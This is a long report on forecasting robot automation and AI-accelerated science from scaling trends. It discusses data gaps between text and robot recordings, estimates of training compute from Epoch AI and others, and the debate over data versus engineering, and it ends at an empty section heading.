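# Forecasting physical automation and AI-driven science from scaling trends outside language

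## What is being forecast and from what evidence

Forecasters of artificial intelligence rely on scaling, the pattern in which a model's errors tend to fall in a regular way as its developers give it more data, a larger network and more computation. Researchers established this pattern most thoroughly in language models, which learn from text. They have since looked for it in robots, self-driving cars, models of scientific data and models that predict how an environment will change. Forecasters use the results to estimate when physical work will be automated and when AI will bring a lasting speed-up in scientific discovery. Good reasoning alone is not enough for either, because building a house takes physical work and showing that a drug works takes an experiment.

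### The two targets

The forecast "robots will do physical work by 2035" is too vague to score. Surveys of AI researchers offer a starting point for a more precise one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), an AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The cost comparison is worth keeping, but the word "every" is less useful because it makes the date depend on the hardest task.

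A checkable target for physical automation starts from a fixed list of manual tasks, such as those in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, and weights each task by the hours people now spend on it. The target date is the first year in which machines can do tasks that make up more than half of those hours. They must do the tasks as well as a competent worker and for less money, including the cost of any remote supervisor. They must also do them in workplaces that are new to them, so a robot that its developers rehearsed on one particular table does not count.

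That is the date on which robots work. Robots are widespread only when machines actually do more than half of those hours, which could be years later because a company can copy software overnight but must build each robot in a factory. Billions of people do physical work, and Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They think it plausible that output would reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand leapt at the end of 2027.

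Robots can also spread before they are very useful. According to Denain and Rivière, most buyers of humanoid robots today want them for research or marketing, so sales figures are poor evidence of capability.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have estimated both whether capable robots will go on sale and how many will be sold. In July 2026, the 112 people who answered *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 by then, up from 45% in October 2025. A robot could meet these criteria and still be unreliable at chores. As of October 2025, the 23 people who answered *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected 3.47 million to be sold for domestic tasks before 2031. Together, these forecasts suggest that capable robots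 will probably be on sale but still rare.

For science, the forecast outcome is an increase in realized discoveries per year, meaning results that experiments have confirmed and that other people use, such as a drug that doctors prescribe or a material in a product. Benchmark scores don't count, and neither do predicted crystals that nobody has made. A checkable forecast specifies a field, a public register (such as drug approvals) and a baseline. One example is a forecast that yearly drug approvals will stay at twice their earlier trend for three years in a row.

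A drug often takes ten years or more to get from discovery to approval, so faster laboratory work would show up late in registers of approved drugs. Counts of drugs entering clinical trials give an earlier signal, but they include many drugs that will fail. A larger research budget could also raise either count, so the forecaster needs to estimate what would have happened without AI.

### The models

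A robot policy is a model that turns sensor readings and instructions into robot movements. Many learn by imitation from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and motor commands. Developers are aiming for a generalist manipulation policy, one that handles many objects, places and tasks with little or no new training. π0.6, from the US company Physical Intelligence, shows their progress so far. Rivière and Denain (2026) report in *Where Autonomy Works* that it can fold 50 items it has not encountered before in an unfamiliar home. The company claims 95% success on t-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, which take its robots at least ten times as long as they take a person.

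A world model predicts how an environment will change in response to actions. A robot can use one to try out a movement before making it, and a developer can use one to train or test a policy without wearing out hardware. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes a family of robot world models that predict a compressed description of what the camera will see rather than its pixels. The researchers score each model by its average error over nine future steps. World models inherit gaps from their data. Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a model trained on successful demonstrations has few examples of failure and so tends to predict that actions will succeed.

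Scientific models come in two broad types. A specialized model learns from one kind of scientific data. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them. Other specialized models approximate slow simulations. MeshGraphNets, which learn how fluids and cloth move, run 10 to 100 times faster than the conventional solvers that produced their training data. *Physical AI* adds that such models are reliable mainly within the conditions they were trained on, and that their errors build up over long runs. The other type is the language-model agent, a general language model that plans and uses tools over many steps and may call specialized models.

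### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a fitted curve, usually a power law, that relates a model's error to its training compute, its data or its size. Training compute means the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers spend on training. In the simplest form, for data,

error = a × N^(−b)

where N is the amount of data, a sets the starting level, and the exponent b sets how fast the error falls. Halving the error requires multiplying N by 2^(1/b). At b = 0.2 that is 2^5, or 32 times the data. A developer with 1,000 hours of recordings and an error of 10% would need 32,000 hours to reach 5%, and about a million to reach 2.5%.

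Small differences in b therefore make large differences in the data needed to halve the error. In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) quote a data-scaling exponent of 0.076 for language models, at which halving the error takes about 9,000 times as much text. For robots, they quote a study of single tasks with exponents between 0.446 and 0.844, at which halving the error takes roughly two to five times as many training objects or environments. They also analyzed 327 papers themselves and found that robot performance improves faster with scale than language performance.

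That comparison makes robotics look somewhat better than it should. The language figure measures errors in predicting text, while the robot figure measures how far a robot falls short of a perfect score. N is the number of words for language and the number of places or objects for robots. Only 13% of the 327 papers included a scaling study, and only one varied compute.

A broader robot policy gives a much smaller exponent. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) tested a policy called GO-1, whose average score rose from 0.47 to 0.58 as its pretraining set grew from 100,000 to 1 million demonstrations. Its shortfall from a perfect score therefore fell from 0.53 to 0.42, which implies an exponent of about 0.1. If the curve held, halving the remaining shortfall would take roughly a thousand times as many demonstrations.

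The simple formula also leaves out the error that remains however much data or model size a developer adds. *Physical AI* gives a fuller version that includes this floor. Suppose the error starts at 1.0 and the floor is 0.3. Halving the total error then means cutting the reducible part from 0.7 to 0.2. At b = 0.2, that takes about 525 times the data, compared with 32 times under the simple formula.

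Forecasters must also choose the shape of the curve. *RoboJEPA* fitted four candidate curves to its models' errors against training compute. On one set of real robot recordings, an ordinary power law, which has a constant exponent, missed held-out results by 2.0 thousandths, while a second-order version missed by 0.6 thousandths. On simulated data the misses were 3.7 and 1.4 thousandths. Extending the ordinary power law over several orders of magnitude would magnify that kind of error.

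### From inputs to output

A forecast that gives a date must link inputs (compute and data) to prediction error, prediction error to real-world success, success to deployment, and deployment to economic or scientific output. A scaling law in the strict sense covers only the first link, and each later one needs its own assumptions.

| Step | What a robot forecast assumes | What a science forecast assumes |
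|---|---|---|
| Inputs to prediction error | The curve holds beyond the largest model so far, and someone can supply the data | The same, including data from new experiments |
| Prediction error to real success | Better predictions of the next movement mean more finished tasks | Better predictions survive an experiment |
| Success to deployment | Reliability, cost and supply satisfy buyers | Laboratories adopt the model and can test its proposals |
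| Deployment to output | Robots take over the tasks that limit output | Trials, staff and equipment keep pace with proposals |

The evidence on whether robots with lower prediction error do better at their tasks is mixed. *Physical AI* cites an experiment in which the version of a policy with the lowest error on held-out data did significantly worse at the tasks than the best-performing version. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained over 100 policies in simulation and rejected action-prediction error as their main yardstick for much the same reason. The mismatch arises partly because errors compound. A small mistake puts the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, which makes its next movement worse, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the number of steps. The link looks stronger in driving. In a study with 500,000 hours of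 driving data, prediction error and measures of how well the model drove both improved as compute grew.

Some researchers fit the scaling curve directly to the failure rate instead of to prediction error. This takes a forecaster part of the way through the second step, but only for the tasks and test conditions in the study. Xu and colleagues did it for a simulated arm that pushes a peg into a hole. With the same robot and learning algorithm, the exponent was 0.72 when the clearance was 10 millimetres and 0.19 when it was 4 millimetres, so no single exponent describes manipulation in general.

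Deployment requires a level of reliability that laboratory studies seldom reach. Raising success from 99% to 99.9% means cutting failures tenfold, which takes about 25 times the data at a scaling exponent of 0.72 and about 180,000 times at 0.19. Rivière and Denain put the success rate of warehouse picking robots, which work in surroundings designed for them, above 99%. Physical Intelligence's robots averaged around 52% on a set of hard household tasks that included turning a key in a lock. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer to new objects and places, and advise readers not to assume it unless a developer has shown it. They worry less about speed, since a slow robot can work 20 hours a day.

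Extrapolation can also underestimate the pace of progress. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing robot scaling laws describe training before deployment or extra computation during a single attempt, but not robots that keep turning their experience on the job into new skills. If large fleets learn that way, the curves fitted so far omit a source of improvement.

Whether deployed robots would raise output much is a separate question. Rivière and Denain describe, without endorsing, the view that manufacturers have already divided their work between narrow machines and people who do the thinking, so nimbler robots would add little. The counterargument is that cheap general-purpose robots would let small firms automate when they cannot afford a custom production line. Similarly, in science, a model that proposes a thousand drug candidates a month does not increase the number of realized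 discoveries if clinics can test only the ten they would have tested anyway.

### Is data a wall or a bill?

Both sides of the main dispute accept that robots have far less training data than language models. They disagree about whether anything can replace data collected from real robots at work, and how fast.

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, makes the best case for a long delay. Robot data must pair video with motor commands, and the internet has almost no recordings of this kind. The largest set he knew of held about one year of recordings, compared with some 100,000 years of reading and viewing for a language model. He argues that simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but a submillimetre error in contact can determine whether a robot hand holds a glass of water or drops it. Ordinary video does not show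 precise finger movements. Robots at work could gather the missing data, but general-purpose robots do not exist yet. Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley who also co-founded a package-sorting company, expects them to arrive eventually, and his question is how long that will take.

The argument also applies to parts of science. The AlphaFold models learned from protein structures that experimenters had been depositing in a public archive since 1971. A field without such an archive has to pay for each measurement.

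The opposing case is that data is an expense, and that money can buy a good deal of it. Generalist AI, also in 2025, reported pretraining on more than 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation, or about 31 continuous years. This is the company's own claim, which it supports with prediction errors rather than completed tasks. If more data becomes available, there is room to increase the compute used to train on it, since Epoch AI finds that the largest manipulation models typically train with about 1% of the compute that frontier models in other domains use. Forecasters call affordable training compute that a field cannot yet use a "compute overhang".

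Stronger general models might also make the robot-data curve irrelevant. ameliakmichael, a Substack writer, suggests that a sufficiently capable frontier model could build realistic simulators, recover the missing movements from existing video, or control robots itself. Scaling laws fitted to today's methods would then underestimate the speed of progress. Early tests partly support this. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned videos of robot workspaces into simulations and wrote control programs inside them. *Physical AI* reports that 10 of 18 tasks succeeded in simulation, and 8 of those 10 also succeeded on real arms. On a harder test of rebuilding a scene and the behaviour in it from video, GPT-6 Astra scored 10.7%, while reconstructions with human help reached 58.8%. ameliakmichael concedes that coding agents have not yet sped up robotics dramatically, which may mean that real-world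 data is hard to do without.

In *The One Nine Thesis*, one of the faster forecasts, jacobrintamaki predicted that by the end of 2026 robots could manipulate objects at human speed with at least 90% general-purpose reliability, by drawing on simulation, video, teleoperation and deployed machines together. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people and that transfer to new settings was rarely demonstrated.

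## Was language unusually rich in data?

How far language models lead robots in training data depends on the unit. Text exceeds robot recordings by a factor of thousands when measured in hours of experience, but a four-year-old child may have taken in slightly more bytes than a language model has.

### Where the 100,000 years come from

Goldberg's "100,000-year data gap" rests on a short calculation, which divides the words in a training set by the speed at which a person reads:

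reading time = words ÷ (words per minute × minutes spent reading per year)

Meta trained Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), or 11 trillion words, according to Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024). A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 84,000 years to finish them.

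That is a reconstruction, because Goldberg gives neither a word count nor a reading speed. In his editorial, the 100,000 years cover both the text and the images used in training, but in an interview published by The Robot Report as *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said he had based the figure on text alone.

Other reasonable inputs give much larger numbers. Yann LeCun, a New York University computer scientist whose company AMI Labs develops world models, did the same calculation for a lecture. *World Models* (LeCun 2026) starts from 20 trillion words and a person who reads nine hours a day, and gets 400,000 years. Most of the difference from Goldberg's figure comes from not having the person read nonstop. Counting all the text developers could use, rather than only what one model used, raises the figure again. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* estimates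 the usable public stock at about 300 trillion tokens, which would take about 1.8 million years to read without a break.

Goldberg wrote that a general-purpose robot with a ChatGPT-sized dataset would arrive in 100,000 years at current collection rates, because the largest robot dataset held about one year of recordings. That estimate assumes collection never speeds up. The gap is better read as an amount of labour, since eight hours of teleoperation yield eight hours of data, as he said in the interview. The dataset would need 877 million hours of recordings, which about 440,000 people could produce in a year of full-time work.

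Goldberg repeated the case in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026). By then Generalist AI had claimed its 31 years of manipulation data, which cuts the ratio from 100,000 to about 3,200.

The calculation does not show how much data a robot needs. Goldberg believes it needs more than a language model does. He argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a sentence is a one-dimensional string drawn from roughly 20,000 common words, while a hand has about 20 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), and the number of possible positions grows exponentially with the degrees of freedom. If each could take just ten positions, a hand would have 10^20 possible poses. This is a good reason to expect manipulation to be hard, but the number of poses is a poor guide to data needs because most of them are useless and each pose in a real movement closely resembles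 the one before.

### How the unit changes the answer

LeCun's lecture contains the best-known argument that text is a smaller source of data than vision. He counts 30 trillion tokens of text at three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has two million optic nerve fibres that each carry about one byte a second, for a total of 1.1 × 10^14 bytes, about a quarter more than the text.

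Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records an earlier version of LeCun's comparison, in which the child received 50 times as much data as the language model. That version assumed ten bytes a second per optic nerve fibre and a smaller body of text. Counting data at the eye's light-sensitive cells would raise the child's total. *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on*, a forum post, estimates the flow there at 162.5 million bytes a second, about 80 times LeCun's figure for the optic nerve. Counting words instead puts the language model ahead. Frank (2023) gives a soft upper limit of 60 million words heard by the age of five, about one three-hundred-thousandth of LeCun's figure of 20 trillion for the model's training text.

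Estimates of the amount of video on the internet are just as unstable. Goldberg credits YouTube with 35,000 years of footage, about a third of his total for text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later updated), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues convert the web's video into 1,350 trillion tokens, 2.6 times their 510 trillion for text on the indexed web (the pages that search engines list). Video's lead is much larger in bytes. According to LeCun, people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes, or 32,000 years of footage per year. At his optic-nerve rate, one year of uploads holds over 20,000 times as many bytes as the text. Goldberg's total for YouTube would cover only about 13 months of uploads at LeCun's upload rate, which suggests that it is much too low.

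Much of video's advantage in bytes comes from neighbouring frames that are almost identical. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a post on the robotics newsletter It Can Think, therefore counts each frame of a robot recording as only one useful token, although encoding an image takes hundreds. LeCun thinks redundancy is an advantage, because a model learning from unlabelled data needs predictable structure. He may be right about learning how scenes change, but that would not supply the missing motor commands.

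A forecast should measure data in the same unit that researchers used to fit the scaling law. If a robot's error fell with the number of different objects and places in its training data, knowing that there were a million hours of data from one warehouse would help the forecaster very little.

### Eight data supplies side by side

The table measures recordings in continuous years of 8,766 hours. The scientific figures are rounded and describe the archives as of around 2025. Protein structures come from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive used to train the AlphaFold models. Crystal structures come from the Cambridge Structural Database, which covers carbon-containing compounds. The weather record is ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

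| Data | Size | By-product or made to order | Records actions? | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, about 300 trillion usable | Free by-product | Not needed, since text is the output | 0–10% a year |
| Internet video | At least 35,000 years on YouTube, probably far more | Free by-product | No motor commands | About 32,000 years of footage a year |
| Driving logs | 57 years in one scaling study | By-product of an expensive fleet | Yes | Waymo's driverless mileage doubled to 100 million miles in the first half of 2025 |
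| Robot manipulation | 31 years claimed by Generalist AI | Mostly made to order | Yes | About 27-fold between two companies' datasets, 2024 to 2025 |
| Protein sequences | Hundreds of millions | By-product of genome sequencing | No | Tens of millions a year |
| Protein structures | More than 230,000 | Other scientists paid, free to download | No, and failed attempts are missing | About 7% a year |
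| Crystal structures | More than 1.2 million | Other scientists paid, bulk use needs a licence | No, and most recipes are missing | About 5% a year |
| Weather records | About 750,000 hourly snapshots since 1940 | By-product of public forecasting | Not needed to forecast weather | One year per year, about 1% |

The robot row covers very different kinds of data. The largest openly available set of robot demonstrations, ABC-130K, holds only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything*. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that the training-data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours in under a year. Goldberg's company Ambi Robotics accumulated 22 years of recordings in four years, but they cover only parcel sorting.

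Companies also record people at work. *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI* lists 100,000 hours of first-person footage from 14,228 industrial workers and a smaller NVIDIA dataset of 20,854 hours with action labels. Adding these hours to robot hours would ignore the differences between a human hand and a robot gripper.

### Was text a special case?

One reason to think language was unusually rich in data is that people had already written the web's text for one another, so the first developers of language models could collect trillions of words without paying anyone to produce them. The writers had also done much of the abstraction. "The glass slipped because it was wet" summarizes a scene that would fill many video frames, and it includes the cause. *Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose* (2026), a blog post, argues that text may exceed usable robot data by five or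 more orders of magnitude when measured by meaning rather than raw bytes. The post acknowledges that this comparison could stop holding if world models learn stable physics from unlabelled video.

The form of the data probably mattered most. A language model learns to predict the next word, and users also want words from it, so every essay or computer program on the web is an example of finished work. A video of someone cracking an egg is much less useful for training a robot, because it doesn't record the forces the fingers apply and it shows a human hand rather than the robot's.

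Proteins are the clearest counterexample to the claim that only text could support a large advance. AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as experiments do, learned from roughly 170,000 measured structures in a public archive. The archive's American operator has used a replacement cost of about $100,000 per structure, which implies a total of some $17 billion, but Google DeepMind downloaded the structures free. This modest set of examples of the desired output was enough when combined with a huge, cheap supply of protein sequences. Comparing the sequences of related proteins helps to show which parts of a molecule touch.

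Weather forecasting needed even fewer examples, if each snapshot of the weather counts as one. GraphCast, another Google DeepMind model, trained on 39 years of ERA5 data, or about 57,000 snapshots taken six hours apart. In 2023 its developers reported that it beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures they tested. Each snapshot holds millions of values, so the same record is large when measured in bytes. ERA5 also relies on engineering, because its makers use a physical model to fill the gaps between observations.

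Weather and proteins, like text, each had a long record that someone else had paid for and that was already in the form the model had to produce. These two fields are weak evidence about science in general, because researchers began with fields that had such records. A forecaster of drug discovery cannot assume that such a record exists. The Protein Data Bank records what a protein looks like, not what happens to a patient who takes a molecule that binds to it, and a material's crystal structure does not show how to make it.

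Free text is also no longer enough for language models. Villalobos and colleagues found that training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year, but expect the stock of text to grow by no more than 10% a year. They projected that models would use up the public stock between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the available data, which would delay the limit but not remove it.

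Developers of language models have responded partly by making data to order. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in 2025 that its R1 model improved its reasoning by attempting mathematics and programming problems whose answers software could check. Building such training environments takes skilled work, so developing language models now involves some of the same expense as robotics. Practice is still cheaper for a language model, because it can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times in parallel for the price of the computation, whereas each attempt by a robot occupies a machine and takes real time. These environments also improve models that had already learned from free text.

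Text was therefore unusually favorable but not unique. Robot manipulation lacks both of text's main advantages, so forecasters should not assume by default that it will progress as fast as language did.

### Data alone, or data with engineering

Roboticists disagree about whether collecting more data is the right response. At the field's main conference, in Atlanta in May 2025, Goldberg moderated a debate on whether data will solve robotics and automation. *Science Robotics* published a written version by Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues alongside Goldberg's editorial.

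MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports that Daniela Rus, the laboratory's director, argued that equations work for controlled settings but cannot capture jobs such as folding laundry. Russ Tedrake, also of MIT, described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the number of demonstrations grew across several tasks, the robot began to recover from its own mistakes, an ability engineers had previously had to program.

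On the other side, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL argued that robot data is scarce and the variety of physical tasks endless, so adding data without structure produces brittle systems. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT warned of systems that work until they suddenly fail. Frank Park of Seoul National University objected that having people generate the data is tedious and expensive, according to *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025), a roboticist's notes on the event. He also thought a robot that handles more than 99 percent of cases could still fail catastrophically on the rest.

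The organizers assigned the sides, and according to those notes all six speakers were somewhere in the middle, so the debate doesn't show how many roboticists hold each view. *The age of empiricism in Physical AI*, an addendum to the debate that makes the case for data, calls data-driven scaling necessary but leaves open whether it is sufficient. Tedrake thought that solving robotics might take decades and would probably need both data and models.

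Goldberg proposes using engineering to get the data. Combining conventional methods for planning and controlling movement with learned components can make a robot reliable enough for customers to pay for, and the robot then records data while it works. He offers Ambi and Waymo as examples. Ambi's machines still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people step in when they do. If this works, manipulation data becomes a by-product of paid work, as driving logs already are.

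Most working robots repeat one task in one place, as *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* points out, so their data lacks variety and may do little to train a robot meant to work anywhere. Cheaper equipment could make varied data easier to collect. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, from the same newsletter, traces the current boom to low-cost teleoperation kits and to hand-held grippers that record a person's movements without a robot. A complete mobile kit with four arms costs a bit over $30,000, about what a single research arm once cost. The newsletter's author, who used to favour engineered methods, now expects data to solve robotics "eventually", though not through teleoperation alone.

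### What a forecaster should record

What limits the supply of data depends on whether developers get it free or have to buy it. Free data, such as text and weather records, is limited by how much exists, and more spending can't add to the record of past weather. The supply of bought data grows with spending, so a forecast of robot data needs assumptions about price and investment. If working robots start to produce data as a by-product, the number of robots at work becomes the limit.

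A forecaster should count unlabelled video separately from teleoperation data, which has action labels, and note how much labelled data developers used alongside the video. For scientific data, the equivalent question is whether a database records what the experimenters did, including the experiments that failed.

The growth rate can matter more than the size of the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that robots needed the full 100,000 years of recordings and started with 31 years. Adding 31 years of data every year would take about 3,200 years. Doubling the total every year would take about 12 years, and growing it tenfold every year would take about three and a half. The 27-fold rise in the table is not enough to show which of these rates applies, because it compares the roughly 10,000 hours behind Physical Intelligence's first general model with a different company's claim about a year later.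 A better record would follow one collector over several years and count new tasks, objects and places as well as hours.

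## Measuring the training compute gap

Epoch AI found that the largest manipulation models train with about 1% of frontier compute, a gap of about 100 times. This estimate depends heavily on what the forecaster counts, and other defensible choices put the gap in the thousands.

### How to estimate training compute

Developers seldom publish a model's training compute, so outsiders have to work it out. For a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, the standard approximation is

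compute = 6 × parameters × tokens processed

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and a token counts again each time the model trains on it. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI lists its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

When the token count is unknown, an outsider can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they probably reached. Estimates from either token counts or chips can be far off. Epoch AI labels the estimates in its *AI Models* database as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30.

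The formula also shows why scarce data limits training compute. A developer with few tokens can use more compute only by enlarging the network or repeating the data, and both eventually stop improving the model.

### Epoch AI's estimate for robots

Epoch AI gathered robot models from published lists, two robotics experts and its own database. It kept the 26 models whose developers had tested them on a real manipulation task and whose compute it could estimate. From these it selected the 14 "leading" models that ranked in the top five by compute when they appeared, and it chose frontier AI models by the same rule. For each group it fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time. It calculated 90% intervals by refitting the line many times to random resamples of the models (bootstrapping).

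On 6 August 2025, the frontier line was about 100 times higher than the robot line. At the start of that month, the robot line was at 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP (interval 5.7 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^25) and the frontier line was at 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP (interval 1.6 × 10^26 to 3.1 × 10^26). Dividing opposite ends of those intervals gives a gap of between 13 and about 540 times. That range overstates the uncertainty somewhat, but the estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

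From January 2018 to August 2025, the robot line rises about 4.5-fold a year and the frontier line about 4.9-fold, so the gap between them widened from about 44-fold to nearly 100-fold. In August 2025 the robot line was at the level the frontier line had reached in autumn 2022.

The robot line probably overstates recent growth. The largest robot entries, at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, date from 2022, and nothing on the 2025 list exceeds 1.4 × 10^24. Even without the 2022 entries, the record rose only from 5.7 × 10^23 in July 2023 to 1.4 × 10^24 in June 2025, about 1.6-fold a year.

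### How counting rules move the gap

Epoch AI's main rule is to count all the compute ever used to train any parameters that affect the robot's actions. The total for Google DeepMind's RT-2 therefore includes the compute for the vision-language model it started from, which includes the compute for two earlier models. Epoch AI counts this inherited training because it improves perception and planning. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) suggests that this benefit has mostly run out. It says existing vision-language models already parse commands and identify objects well enough that a better one usually does not make a better robot.

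PaLM-SayCan, which Epoch AI calls a major outlier, is an extreme case of the rule. Google used its unchanged language model PaLM to choose the robot's next step, so almost all of the entry's 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP went into training on text. Inner Monologue, another PaLM-based system, is listed with the same total. Fitting the line to the other 12 leading models barely changes the growth rate but widens the gap to about 230-fold.

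The gap widens much more if we count only robot-specific training. Epoch AI could separate out that compute for 10 of the 26 models, and the largest amount was about 10^23 FLOP, for NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5. Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 5,000 times as much.

| Robot figure | FLOP | Frontier figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line, August 2025 | 2.3 × 10^24 | Trend line, 2.2 × 10^26 | About 100 |
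| Trend line without the two PaLM systems | About 10^24 | Trend line, 2.2 × 10^26 | About 230 |
| Largest 2025 model, a Cosmos world model fine-tuned for robot control | 1.4 × 10^24 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | About 360 |
| Largest robot-specific training | About 10^23 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | About 5,000 |
| Physical Intelligence's π0.5, inherited compute included | 6.1 × 10^22 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | About 8,000 |

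The gap could look too wide because Epoch AI leaves out compute spent on simulation and on generating training data, as it does for frontier models. NVIDIA's Cosmos world models supplied data for its robot model GR00T-N1, and the largest of them took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, some 20 times GR00T-N1's total. Including that compute would cut the gap between GR00T-N1 and Grok 4 from a factor of about 3,600 to about 160.

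Epoch AI also dropped any model whose compute it could not estimate within 1.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 30). One of these was Gemini Robotics, which Google DeepMind built on Gemini, a frontier model. If the version it used took as much compute as Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the gap with the frontier trend would shrink to a factor of about 14 under Epoch AI's own rule. Epoch AI searched papers and industry news up to July 2025 and found no convincing evidence of larger training runs than those it listed.

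The right way to count training compute depends on the forecast. Someone extending a scaling law should use the same definition of compute as the original fit, while someone asking how much compute robot data can absorb should use the robot-specific figure.

### Robot models since August 2025

Newer robot models are bigger, but their developers publish less about compute. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* plots pretraining compute only relative to that of its 7-billion-parameter model. The announcement of its 2026 successor, *GEN-1*, credits more data, more compute and better algorithms but doesn't give the total compute.

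The formula gives a rough estimate for GEN-0. Its 270,000 hours of recordings are about a billion seconds. If each second yields 1,000 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model would use about 4 × 10^22 FLOP to go through the data once, and 4 × 10^23 to go through it ten times. The second figure is four times Epoch AI's largest robot-specific amount and about 1/1,200 of Grok 4's. To use as much compute as Llama 3.1-405B, the model would have to go through its data about 900 times.

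Extending Epoch AI's trend lines to October 2026 gives about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for robot models and 1.4 × 10^27 for frontier models, a gap of about 110 times. The robot figure would require a model with about ten times the compute of the largest on the 2025 list. Robot compute has grown slowly since 2023, so a total gap of several hundred times is a better guess for 2026 than 100, unless the comparison includes robots built directly on frontier models.

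### Scientific models

Biology has the best training compute records of any scientific field. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in February 2026, catalogues 1,196 models. The small subset with compute estimates ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, and the largest runs used about two orders of magnitude less compute than frontier AI models.

| Model | What it learns from | Training compute (FLOP) |
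|---|---|---|
| ESM2-150M (Meta, 2022) | Protein sequences | About 9 × 10^20 |
| AlphaFold 2 (Google DeepMind, 2021) | Protein structures and sequences | About 3 × 10^21 |
| ProtBERT (2021) | Protein sequences | 6 × 10^21 to 10^22 |
| GraphCast (Google DeepMind, 2023) | Weather records | About 9 × 10^21 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (Tsinghua and BioMap, 2023) | Protein sequences | About 6 × 10^23 |
| ESM3 (EvolutionaryScale, 2024) | Protein sequences, structures and functions | About 10^24 |
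| Evo 2 (Arc Institute, 2025) | DNA | About 2 × 10^24 |

These figures come from different methods. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) applies the token formula to ESM2-150M, which has 150 million parameters and processed 1.02 trillion tokens in training. The same formula gives the Evo 2 figure, from 40 billion parameters and about 9 trillion DNA letters. The AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast estimates are based on the chips used and the training time, and assume the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. GraphCast trained for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips.

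*ProtModernBERT* puts ProtBERT's training compute at 6 × 10^21 FLOP, while Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts it at 10^22 FLOP or more. Differences of this size between estimates are normal and have little effect on the compute gap.

FLOP totals are harder to find for materials models, which predict the properties of crystals and molecules. A forecaster can calculate an upper limit from the hardware and training time a developer reports. For example, 1,000 days on one NVIDIA A100 comes to at most about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

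Growth in training compute for biology models has slowed. Epoch AI found that compute for models of protein and DNA sequences rose 8- to 10-fold a year over the six years to early 2024. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov used a larger dataset and found that compute grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021, then more slowly.

According to a related Epoch AI analysis, training compute has recently grown 3.7-fold a year for protein language models, which learn from sequences as language models learn from text. It has grown 2.2-fold a year for specialized protein models such as AlphaFold, which use about a tenth as much compute. Both rates are below the frontier's 4.9-fold, so the gap is probably widening.

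Those rates are sensitive to how many models are included. Epoch AI kept only the top four at each date. Keeping the top ten changes the rates to 2.7 for protein language models (interval 0.7 to 8.3) and 4.3 for specialized models (interval 0.3 to 22), which reverses their order. The specialized rate is too uncertain to extrapolate far.

### The overhang argument

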